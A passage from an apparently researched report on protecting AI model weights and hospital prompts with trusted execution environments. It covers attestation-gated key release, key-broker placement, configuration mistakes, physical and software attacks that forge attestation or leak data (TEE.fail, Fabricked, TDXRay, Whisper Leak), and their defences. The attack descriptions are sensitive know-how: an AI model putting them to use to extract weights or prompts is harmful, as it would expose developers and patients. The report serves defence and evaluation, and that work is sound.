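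If one of the developer's own engineers changes a line of code to fix a bug, the key broker refuses this version as well, because any change to the code changes the hash, whatever its purpose. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* warns that a change to the kernel, the drivers, the inference server or any setting relevant to the policy changes the measurement. Someone has to record and approve the new value before the machine can receive production keys again. If the developer installs a security update on all its servers and forgets this step, the hospital's service will not resume after the restart.

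The example assumes that the hardware measures the serving program, which is not always true. Many companies run their software in containers under Kubernetes, a system that assigns each container to a machine and starts it there. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem this creates. The company runs many containers inside one confidential virtual machine and starts them after the machine has launched. The launch measurement covers the software that starts the containers but not the containers themselves. Two containers with different code therefore have identical attestation, and if the key broker relied on the launch measurement alone, either could fetch the other's keys.

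Confidential AI had to give each workload its own identity that the processor could include in its signed report. It could not take this identity from the Kubernetes control software, because that software is outside the TEE and could supply a false one. In the finished design, a container gets no key if it runs a different program or starts the approved program with different options.

NVIDIA's reference design for containers uses a narrower boundary. It gives each pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together) its own small virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The evidence sent to the key broker then covers that pod's workload and the rules under which it runs.

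The measurement may also leave out the model. Because the serving program loads whatever weights it receives, a provider could replace the promised model with a cheaper one without changing the program's hash. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, prevents this with a hash tree. Its software divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until a single root hash remains, which the attestation covers. When the program reads a block, the operating system checks it against the tree, so it can detect a changed block without rehashing terabytes of weights. Android phones have used the same technique to protect their system software since 2013. The hospital can use the attested root to confirm that the model hasn't changed since yesterday, without seeing the weights.

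### Who has read the code

A matching measurement shows which program is running, but not what it does with patient records, so someone has to audit the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to arrange this. The developer and the cloud company could own the code jointly and check it for each other, but the hospital would still have to trust their audit. Alternatively, the code could be open source, so that the hospital could also inspect it or pay someone to do so. The serving program may rarely need changes, so a careful audit could remain useful for a long time.

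NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the parties don't usually need unrestricted access to each other's code and can instead agree on signed software, network rules, logging rules and a policy for releasing keys. It reserves source review and reproducible builds for sensitive cases, especially code that handles customers' data, which surely includes patient records.

A signature is weaker evidence than an audit. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that producers of models and AI software attach signed claims about them. The signature ties the claims to their author, and the user must first decide whether to trust that author. If the developer signs a statement that its program keeps no logs, the hospital knows who made the statement but has no independent evidence that it is true.

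Even a thorough audit leaves a gap between the source code and the binary, the compiled program that the processor runs. The hardware measures the binary. If the developer compiles it, the developer could add a few lines that the auditors never saw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest three ways of closing the gap:

- With a reproducible build, one party publishes the binary and the others compile the same source themselves. If all the results are identical, the published binary came from the published source. An ordinary build often fails this test for harmless reasons, for instance because the compiler writes the date into the file. The compiled program, the container image around it and the final package for the TEE must all be reproducible.
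- Analysts can compare the binary with the source using tools such as BinDiff. This works without a reproducible build, but someone has to judge whether each difference is harmless.
- A third party or an open-source project can build the program and publish evidence for the binary. The other parties then have to check that the evidence is genuine.

A public log of approved versions guards against a developer who publishes clean code for the auditors but gives one customer's servers a special version with its own valid signature. If the hospital's software accepts only measurements that appear in the log, and nobody can delete entries, the developer cannot use the special version without listing its measurement where anyone can see it. The log doesn't show that a version is safe, so it helps only if people examine the entries.

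Standards for this kind of record are still in development. In August 2026, OPAQUE (2026), a confidential computing company, announced TRACE, a common format for evidence about what an AI system ran and which policies applied to it. TRACE builds on existing standards for software provenance and transparency. The announcement is a press release, so it shows what the companies involved intend but gives little indication of how well the format works.

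Nobody outside NVIDIA can fully audit the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports a lack of public specifications and reconstructs the attestation process from scattered sources and experiments. The hospital can confirm that the GPU runs NVIDIA-approved firmware, but it has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

### Where to put the key broker

The key broker can release the data key to anyone its policy allows, so whoever controls the broker can access the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the broker.

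| Place | Main advantage | Who could obtain the key improperly |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service, under the developer's account | Easy to set up, often with built-in checks of attestation reports | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the developer's account |
| A machine that the developer controls | The cloud company has no control over the keys | Anyone who takes over that machine or finds a flaw in its software |
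| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Anyone who breaks the TEE or finds a flaw in the broker's code |

The first option is the most convenient, but a stolen password can defeat it. Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's login to the developer's Amazon cloud account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. The key's policy allows decryption only by an approved TEE, but the administrator can edit that policy, so the attacker adds a rule that also allows decryption from the stolen account. The attacker can then use the key service to decrypt the weights without touching the TEE or forging a report.

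The cloud company could bypass the policy as well, since it runs the key service, so the developer still has to trust it.

If the developer runs the broker on its own machine, the cloud company no longer holds the keys. The developer then has to build a secure key service and write code that validates attestation reports correctly, both of which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult to engineer. If the validation code has a bug, a malicious program may pass the check. The key service and the TEE also have to communicate over an outside network, often the internet.

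Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this second option eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. That seems too strong, because the option removes one set of administrators but still relies on the developer's own to run its machine. NVIDIA's threat model lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers that confidential computing doesn't cover.

The third option avoids the outside connection and is the only one that meets RAND's requirement for SL4 and SL5 that the key originate in the TEE and stay there. It is awkward to run because, in some systems, a confidential virtual machine has no lasting storage and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart. The developer can keep one TEE running permanently and store the key in its encrypted memory, but if that TEE stops, the key is lost and nobody can decrypt the weights encrypted under it.

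Confidential AI combines the last two options by running the key broker in a separate confidential virtual machine. This hides the keys from whoever operates the broker's server, and a single broker can supply many machines. However, the model owner creates the key elsewhere and sends it to the broker, so the arrangement does not meet RAND's condition.

For any of the three, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the developer to log every use of the key. The log may reveal a theft, but only after the thief has the weights. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the broker offline except when a TEE has to load the weights, so that a stolen account is useless most of the time.

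### Mistakes that release the key

Debug mode, like the policy edit, is one of several ways to lose the weights without any flaw in the hardware. It is a hardware setting that lets engineers see inside a TEE while they develop software for it. If the key broker sends keys to a TEE in debug mode, the host can read the weights as soon as the program decrypts them. The key broker must therefore refuse any report that shows debug mode is on, even if the program is approved.

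A policy can also be too broad from the start. It might contain a rule, perhaps left over from testing, that allows decryption outside the TEE, or it might let too many employees change it. The list of approved measurements needs the same protection, because anyone who can add a value to it can approve their own program. In NVIDIA's version of the procedure for containers, the software supplier and the operator of the machines register the expected values. The TEE is supposed to keep the operator out, so the model owner would be wise to check every value before the key broker uses it.

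Developers may forget to remove old versions from the list of approved measurements. Suppose researchers find a flaw in last year's serving program that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE. The developer fixes the flaw and moves every server to the new version, but leaves the old measurement on the list. An attacker who controls the host can start the old program, which is genuine, correctly signed and still approved. The program receives the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". To prevent it, the developer has to withdraw approval from the old version as soon as the last server stops using it, or sooner if the flaw is serious enough to justify interrupting the service.

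The build system is an attractive target because attestation can't detect malicious code added during compilation. That code becomes part of the binary that the developer measures and approves, so every later check succeeds. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, Aumasson and Merino showed how this could happen with Intel's SGX. The tools for building enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with altered copies. A reproducible build would reveal tampering on one machine, but only if the other parties obtained their tools independently, since the same altered compiler would give everyone the same altered program.

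Ready-made software in the image poses a similar risk. It often includes a base operating system, a language such as Python and many code libraries, and a flaw in any of them could let an attacker take over the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

Some of these mistakes can expose the developer's weights years later. Companies often keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, assuming they are useless without the key. An attacker can copy them now and wait for an error in the policy, a stolen account or an advance in code-breaking. Correcting the policy doesn't help if the attacker already has the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, because a leak of that key would expose them all.

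### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that lets customers run its model on their own servers would have to agree on these checks with each customer. In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for stating the conditions under which a machine may decrypt a model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, it consists of a preliminary specification, a Python software kit and a public set of tests. OPAQUE intends it for AI companies whose customers insist on running the model on infrastructure they control, including clouds that must stay within one country.

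The developer signs the conditions, and the weights remain encrypted until the customer's machine proves it meets them. The exchange closely resembles the seven steps above. The developer can choose whether to require attestation from the GPU as well as the processor.

The developer can also withdraw access later if the conditions change, by refusing the next request for a key. This does not remove the key from a TEE that already has it, so the withdrawal takes effect only when the program has to request the key again.

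OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, presents the standard as a reversal of existing practice, in which confidential computing protects the customer from the model. That exaggerates its novelty, since NVIDIA and Confidential AI describe key release for the same purpose. The standard does usefully add a common way to write down the terms, so developers and customers could avoid each inventing their own.

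OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The company also says that two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, as a reproducible build should.

The public tests cover much less. They include 91 checks, split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and all of them pass. But they run on made-up evidence, signed under certificates created for the tests, and they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The demonstration runs the key broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so anyone can try it on a laptop that has no TEE. The checks show that the code follows its own rules, such as refusing to release a key when the evidence doesn't match, but not that a particular server isolates memory or measures its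 software correctly. A developer would have to test that on the machine it plans to use.

The last problem that Help Net Security points out would remain even with real hardware. The key broker accepts a report because it is signed with a chip's secret key, but researchers have shown that an attacker can extract that key and use it to sign a false report with a signature that looks genuine.

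## Attacks that have broken the hardware's protection

In 2025, researchers extracted the keys used to sign attestation reports by observing encrypted memory on Intel servers. They could do this without breaking the encryption because it reveals which data repeat.

### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a similar method. For each 16-byte block of data P, the processor stores the ciphertext

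```
C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T
```

Here E_K1 is encryption under a secret key, and ⊕ (XOR) combines two strings of bits. The tweak T depends on the block's physical address, so the same data give different ciphertexts at different addresses. But until the key changes, the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of the recent physical attacks.

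Suppose the program that handles the hospital's records keeps a flag in a block of its own, set to 1 if the current patient has HIV and to 0 otherwise. Someone who can see the block's ciphertext while the program works through five patients might record this:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext of the flag | 9f… | 9f… | 4c… | 9f… | 4c… |

Patients 1, 2 and 4 share one value, and patients 3 and 5 share the other. If the observer knows that patient 1 is HIV-negative, perhaps because they submitted that record as a test, then patients 3 and 5 must be positive. This works only because the block has two possible values; a block that could hold any 16 bytes would hardly ever repeat.

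Intel's SGX for desktop chips did not have this weakness, since its tweak changed on every write. But it could encrypt only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to encrypt a terabyte on servers. *TEE.fail* reports that the server version dropped the changing tweak, along with the checks that would detect altered or replayed memory.

Repetition in encrypted memory reveals little about model weights. Each block holds eight two-byte weights, and the weights don't change while the model runs, so an observer has nothing to compare them with. Cryptographic keys are a better target because programs use them in repetitive calculations, and a key of a few dozen bytes can give access to everything else.

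### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues disclosed an attack on servers that used the newer DDR5 memory with fifth-generation Intel Xeon or AMD Zen 5 processors. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's memory module and its slot, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They built their set-up from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at around $170,000.

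The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). This hardly counts as an extra obstacle, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all promise protection against a hostile operating system (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

On the Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues attacked a small Intel program that holds the key behind all of a server's attestation reports. To make a signature, the program works through a secret number a few bits at a time, looking up a table entry for each group of bits. Because the encryption is deterministic, they could match the ciphertext of each lookup to a table entry and read off the bits. The bits from a single signature were enough to calculate the key. Intel's own check rated the machine as fully up to date.

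With that key they could sign a report for any program on any computer. Key release then fails at the fifth of its seven steps. An attacker writes the approved measurement and their own public key into a false report. The key broker finds a valid chain of certificates back to Intel and sends the data key to an ordinary program, which can copy the weights to disk. Guarding the developer's servers doesn't prevent this, because the compromised processor can be anywhere.

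Chuang and colleagues tested this on real software, including dstack, Phala Network's kit for running containers inside TDX. They combined a forged processor report with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The attack exploited the weak link between the two reports described in the previous section. It did not break the GPU's confidential mode, which was on in the computer that supplied the genuine report.

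Better protection for Intel's signing program would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also read a private key directly out of an enclave belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain system, and used it to get the network's master key. They extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 as well. Zen 5's Ciphertext Hiding feature prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. The private key that a TEE creates to receive the data key might be vulnerable in the same way, depending on how the program uses it.

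Two attacks on SGX with older DDR4 memory had appeared a month earlier. WireTap, from largely the same team, passively reads ciphertext. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts its cost at under $1,000 and its duration at under 45 minutes. Battering RAM actively interferes with memory, using an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same physical location. Intel acknowledges that this gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

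### Attacks with software alone

Some attacks don't need the circuit board. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that exploits how the processor sets up its internal memory routing during start-up. A malicious cloud company could use it to read and write the memory of a confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The researchers claim a 100% success rate without physical access or code running inside the victim's machine. This is worse for the hospital than TEE.fail in one respect, because an intruder could carry it out from another country.

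*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attacker runs code on the chip's small security processor, then reads the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The seed is stored in fuses, which a firmware update cannot rewrite. An attacker with the seed could presumably sign attestation reports that falsely list newer, repaired firmware, which would explain the title.

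Both attacks exploit flaws in a particular design, and the TDX module has had flaws as well. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how reviewers examined the module's source code, partly with Google's Gemini models, found bugs, and wrote proof-of-concept exploits. Because Intel publishes the code, outsiders can look for such bugs before an attacker does.

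### Copying the model

An attacker may also try to reconstruct a model without stealing any key. The best-known attempt is *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu et al., 2024), which targeted neural networks running on a processor with AMD's SEV protection switched on. The hypervisor could read the encrypted memory and see which blocks repeated as the network computed. *HyperTheft* used a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights, to turn those patterns into a working model. The attacker didn't need valid inputs for the target network or any knowledge of its structure.

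Researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data, across several versions of the PyTorch machine-learning library and with models compiled into standalone programs. The resulting substitute doesn't contain the victim model's original weights, but it behaves like the victim and can help with further attacks, such as recovering training data.

This attack is unlikely to scale to large language models. Test accuracy measures how often a model picks the right label, and labels are much easier to imitate than open-ended text. A hypernetwork would also have to produce hundreds of billions of weights instead of one small network's. A GPU server in confidential mode removes most of the signal as well, because the host cannot read the GPU's memory and PCIe encryption produces different ciphertext each time the same data is sent.

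*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights from neural networks in Intel SGX enclaves without looking at ciphertext. An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to each intermediate value. Many implementations read different parts of memory for different values, and the host can see which part because it manages the memory pages. The study found such implementations in widely used machine-learning frameworks. Developers can fix this by writing functions that access memory the same way for every input, as they already do in cryptographic code.

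A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions also depend on the numbers it processes, even when its memory is encrypted. *Kraken* (2026), which studies the emissions, acknowledges that extraction is hard for models with billions or trillions of weights, but notes that an attacker may not need them all. Many companies adapt a public model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker then needs to extract only the additional weights, because the rest are public. The subtitle of *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), "Power Analysis for Weight Extraction Is Harder Than You Think," expresses more scepticism about the related attack through power use.

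### Prompts that leak through memory accesses

The hospital's prompts are much smaller than the weights and easier to recover. TDXRay, a 2026 attack on Intel TDX, targets the tokenizer, the part of the serving program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table, and each piece has its own place in memory. *OTRO* (2026) explains that a hostile host can follow these lookups in units of 64 bytes and work out the text from their addresses. The attack ran against an unmodified confidential virtual machine whose memory stayed encrypted. Across several model families, the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

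The GPU's confidential mode would not have prevented this attack if the tokenizer ran on the CPU, as it usually does. *OTRO* proposes to hide the tokenizer's lookups with oblivious memory, which shuffles data and adds extra accesses so that the memory addresses no longer depend on the text.

A related attack, *SparSEEty* (2026), recovers tokens from a conversation when the serving program saves work by loading only the weights each token needs. The host cannot read the weights, but it supplies the disk and manages the memory, so it can see which disk sectors the virtual machine requests and where in memory the data goes. A program that loads the whole model at the start and keeps it in memory would not reveal this pattern to the host.

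AMD classes all these techniques as known, documented and outside its threat model in its *TDXRay* bulletin, and advises developers to write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. It took the same position in its *SNPeek* bulletin, on a toolkit that measures such leaks in SEV-SNP, but added that Zen 5 hides ciphertext and performance counters from the hypervisor. The coding advice is sound for a few hundred lines of cryptography, but a modern inference server has far more code, most of it written for speed. Attackers can also learn information from message sizes and response times without access to the host.

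### Attacks on ordinary GPUs

Three attacks from 2026 show that one customer of a GPU server can spy on another. None of them had to defeat confidential mode.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. An ordinary user's program flipped a bit in the tables that control access to GPU memory and gained access to all of that memory. The program could then read the weights of another user's language model, steal cryptographic keys and eventually take over the whole computer. The attack was on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that predates NVIDIA's confidential mode, with error correction turned off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that offered such cards with error correction off by default, since turning it on can slow the card by up to 10%. According to Lin and colleagues,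 nobody has yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre GPUs, but NVIDIA's own security notice suggests that newer generations may be affected.

The other two attacks use delays to infer information about a neighbour. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) targets NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor with a Hopper GPU. NVIDIA can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers, but the partitions share the counters that decide when to move data into GPU memory. By watching for delays in these moves, a spy in one partition could identify, with around 90% accuracy, which language model ran in another, and estimate the length of its prompts to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA replied that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse. The spy and the victim ran in containers that shared a GPU driver, and neither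 ran inside a TEE.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used one GPU to spy on another in the same server. The GPUs share the server's main memory, so traffic from one slightly slows the other. From these delays, they ranked a language model's responses by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). When a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, they could also tell whether it had refused a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy. The attack failed on about a third of fresh runs, and it did not work against a common production set-up whose memory traffic came in short bursts. They did not test confidential mode, but encryption does not remove the delays, so a TEE might not stop this attack. Putting the customers who use the two GPUs on separate memory controllers nearly eliminates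 the signal.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the memory attacks work. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 statement that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed memory. It issued no CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement keeps the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same answer to an earlier attack.

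Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chip makers' own documents did exclude physical attacks, but the Confidential Computing Consortium expects a TEE to withstand fairly simple attempts to listen in on the wires between chips. An attack using a device that hobbyists can build for under $1,000 surely counts as simple. How much the exclusion matters depends on who can open the server.

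The hospital can accept this weakness if the server really is in a well-run data centre. Neither a network intruder nor an administrator working from another building can insert a circuit board, so the TEE still keeps out most of the people who could read an ordinary server's memory. But it no longer frees the hospital from trusting the cloud company, whose technicians can open the racks. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure that they trust their cloud, which is a much weaker assurance than confidential computing's original promise that they wouldn't need to.

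When the weights are on a customer's premises, the exclusion covers the main threat, because the customer owns the server, controls its operating system, and can take as long as it likes. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as platforms to which the DDR5 attack applies, so choosing a newer one of these doesn't help. A scheme such as the Weight Custody Manifest therefore relies partly on contracts and on the customer's reputation. It would stop a careless or mildly curious customer, but probably not one willing to spend $1,000 and a few weeks to get the weights.

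A state-backed insider is harder still to stop. An intelligence agency can recruit a technician or pressure the cloud company, then leave a device in place for months. It could also fund an attack on the GPU package itself. Because chip makers exclude these physical attacks from the protection they promise, the model owner has to provide the physical security that RAND requires, with guards, cameras, locked racks and rules that no one may work on a server alone.

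### What can be repaired

Updates can repair the software flaws. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a process called TCB Recovery, in which Intel issues new signed components and operators install them. A key broker can then use attestation to check whether a machine has them. In December 2025, AMD similarly released fixes for an attack on its security processor that required physical access. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the attack was outside the threat model, but the company released the fixes as an additional layer of defence. AMD could fix the flaw because it was in firmware. The memory encryption engine, however, is part of the chip, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change it.

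A chip maker can revoke a stolen signing key, but only if somebody notices the theft. Reading memory passively leaves no mark in the attestation report, and the thief can use the key on another machine long afterwards. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that someone could extract the key from a second-hand processor months or years before a data centre buys it. Guards at the data centre could not prevent this. Sakurai suggests that the new owner reset the platform's keys before putting the machine into service.

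A more practical defence for now is to check where the machine is. The key broker accepts a report only from a processor that a trusted organisation has listed as its own. The chip maker's certificate ties the signing key to one processor's identity number, so a borrowed or forged report from an unlisted machine fails. The check also protects the hospital when an attacker redirects its connection to a genuine TEE that runs the approved program on a machine the attacker can physically open.

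Several versions exist. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define Intel's, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which relies on a TPM, a separate security chip in the server, or on a virtual version of one. Sakurai compares these with three others, including Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor:

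| Method | Who vouches for the machine | TEEs covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud companies | SEV-SNP | Apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's POE | The owner | SGX and TDX | Intel only |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | TPMs have flaws of their own, and each TPM report takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
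| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any with a readable chip number | Costly checks, such as members visiting the machine |
| TEE Anchor | The owner | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | A prototype, tested on CCA only in emulation |

TEE Anchor adds around 5 milliseconds to a check on TDX or SGX, which is too little to justify leaving it out. The owner can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. But all five methods rely on the organisation named on the certificate to keep attackers away from the hardware, so they don't protect against that organisation's own staff. If a model runs on a customer's premises, the certificate would correctly identify the machine as the customer's, but it wouldn't stop the customer from attacking the hardware.

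Fixing these flaws properly requires new hardware. Part of the fix is authentication, in which the processor stores a short check value with each block of memory and rejects data that don't match. Intel already offers a mode with a 29-bit check value, which gives a random change about a one in 537 million chance of passing. It recommends this mode against Battering RAM on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Authentication does not help against TEE.fail, because that attack only reads data.

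The other part is freshness. If every write used a new tweak, as in the old desktop SGX, repeated data would no longer give repeated ciphertext, but the processor would have to track a counter for every block across terabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on doing this at scale. In the meantime, software can imitate it. A passage from Goodin's article, which a reader quoted under Schneier's post, describes putting a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data before encryption. This doubles the memory the data need, which is acceptable for a handful of keys but hardly practical for a model that already fills the server.

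## What the guarantees cover for prompts and weights, and what still leaks

Suppose chip makers repaired every flaw in the hardware. A TEE would then guarantee two things:

- Nobody outside the TEE can read the data inside it while the program works on them, or change them unnoticed.
- A client that checks the attestation report knows which code will receive its data.

Everything else depends on that code. Both guarantees still hold if the approved program leaks the data.

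Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare the ideal service to an end-to-end encrypted conversation with the model. They treat the customer's ability to check the code as optional. If a hospital can't check the code, its records may still be safe from the cloud company, but it has to trust the developer's account of what the program does with them.

### Where the encryption ends

The hospital's computer encrypts each record before sending it. In many web services, a front-end server then decrypts the record, checks the customer's account, and forwards the request to a machine with spare capacity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the cloud company runs this server, re-encrypting the record before it enters the TEE is pointless, because the company could already have read it.

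The alternative is to decrypt prompts inside the TEE. The hospital can encrypt them with the public key in the attestation report, or use a key service that lets only the approved TEE decrypt them. The front end then handles ciphertext, so it cannot filter prompts, cache them or choose a machine by their content. A service that needs any of these functions has to run them inside the TEE.

A browser shows the same padlock in both cases. To tell them apart, the hospital needs software that checks the attestation report, and it must trust that software. If the provider sends the software each time someone opens a web page, it could later send a version that skips the check.

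Weights and prompts reach the TEE by separate routes and under separate keys, so a front end can read every record without exposing the weights. Conversely, a provider may run a public model in a TEE to which customers encrypt their prompts directly, which protects the prompts even though the weights are not secret.

Weights can also leak before they reach the TEE. The developer usually trains the model on ordinary servers, which leaves unencrypted copies behind. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may defeat the TEE's protection, and suggest either destroying those copies once the encrypted version exists or training the model inside a TEE as well.

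### Ways out for a prompt

Suppose the hospital uses the better design, and an encrypted record arrives in the TEE. Once the program decrypts it, the record can leave the TEE by several routes.

The most obvious way for prompts to leak is through logs. Developers record requests to find faults, and a program that crashes may write the data it was processing into an error report. An auditor therefore has to read the error-handling and debugging code as closely as the code that processes prompts.

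Data can also leak from storage. Many services keep the key-value cache from a long prompt to avoid recomputing it, and chat services keep past conversations. Either may end up on a disk outside the TEE. The program can encrypt them first, but the protection then depends on who can get the key. If the hospital holds the key, or a key broker releases it only to an approved TEE, the stored conversation is about as safe as the live one. If the provider's ordinary database software holds the key, the provider can read the hospital's history at any time.

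The model may also send part of the record elsewhere when it searches documents or uses outside tools. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program searches documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. If the model checks two drugs in an outside interaction database, the company running the database learns which drugs the patient takes, and perhaps more if the query includes other details from the record. The hospital can ask for tools that run in their own attested TEEs, or for a short list of permitted destinations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to keep a TEE's outside connections to a minimum and to update the list whenever the program changes.

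Some information never enters the TEE. The provider usually knows who the customer is, which network address each request came from, when it arrived and how many tokens it used, because it runs the account and sends the bill. Such data can identify individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an investigation into companies that were copying its Claude models. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, and noticed that accounts shared payment methods. A TEE would have hidden the prompts, but Anthropic would still have had much of this evidence. A hospital reveals less about its individual doctors if it sends all its requests through one account, and a little less again if a relay hides the network addresses.

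### What a stream of encrypted packets reveals

Chat services usually send a reply as the model produces it, a token or a few tokens at a time. The encryption that web services use hides the text but preserves its length:

```
size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C
```

where C is a constant. Suppose each packet carries one token, and C is 100 bytes. A reply that begins "The patient has HIV" might produce packets of 103, 108, 104 and 104 bytes, because every word after the first brings a space with it. Anyone watching the network can subtract 100 and get the length of each token. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such sequences of lengths into plausible sentences.

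Knowing the topic of a conversation may be enough to harm someone. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one subject, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes of the encrypted packets and the time between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings and tested them on versions of the question they had not seen.

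Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if it finds every target conversation and raises no false alarms. In the paper's table, the best classifier reached at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models. Packet sizes revealed more than timing did. The attack worked less well on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). Gemini sent its text in larger chunks, but that doesn't fully explain the lower scores, since Alibaba's Qwen models sent more than four tokens at a time and the attack still scored 99% on them.

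McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in 10,001 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is somewhat doubtful because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to measure such a low error rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged one of them, only about a fifth of the conversations it flagged in real traffic with so few target conversations would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

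They tested three defences:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, where the defences worked less well than on most other models.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Azure now add a field of random text to each streamed response, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft no longer considers the problem a practical risk on Azure.

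The drop from 97.5% to 92.9% supports that conclusion better than its size suggests. In the projection for rare topics, every model that scored below 94% produced at least 24 false alarms for each correct hit when the classifier was set to catch a tenth of the target conversations. But an eavesdropper who watches one person for months can combine many weak signals, and Microsoft tested its own service against an attack it already knew.

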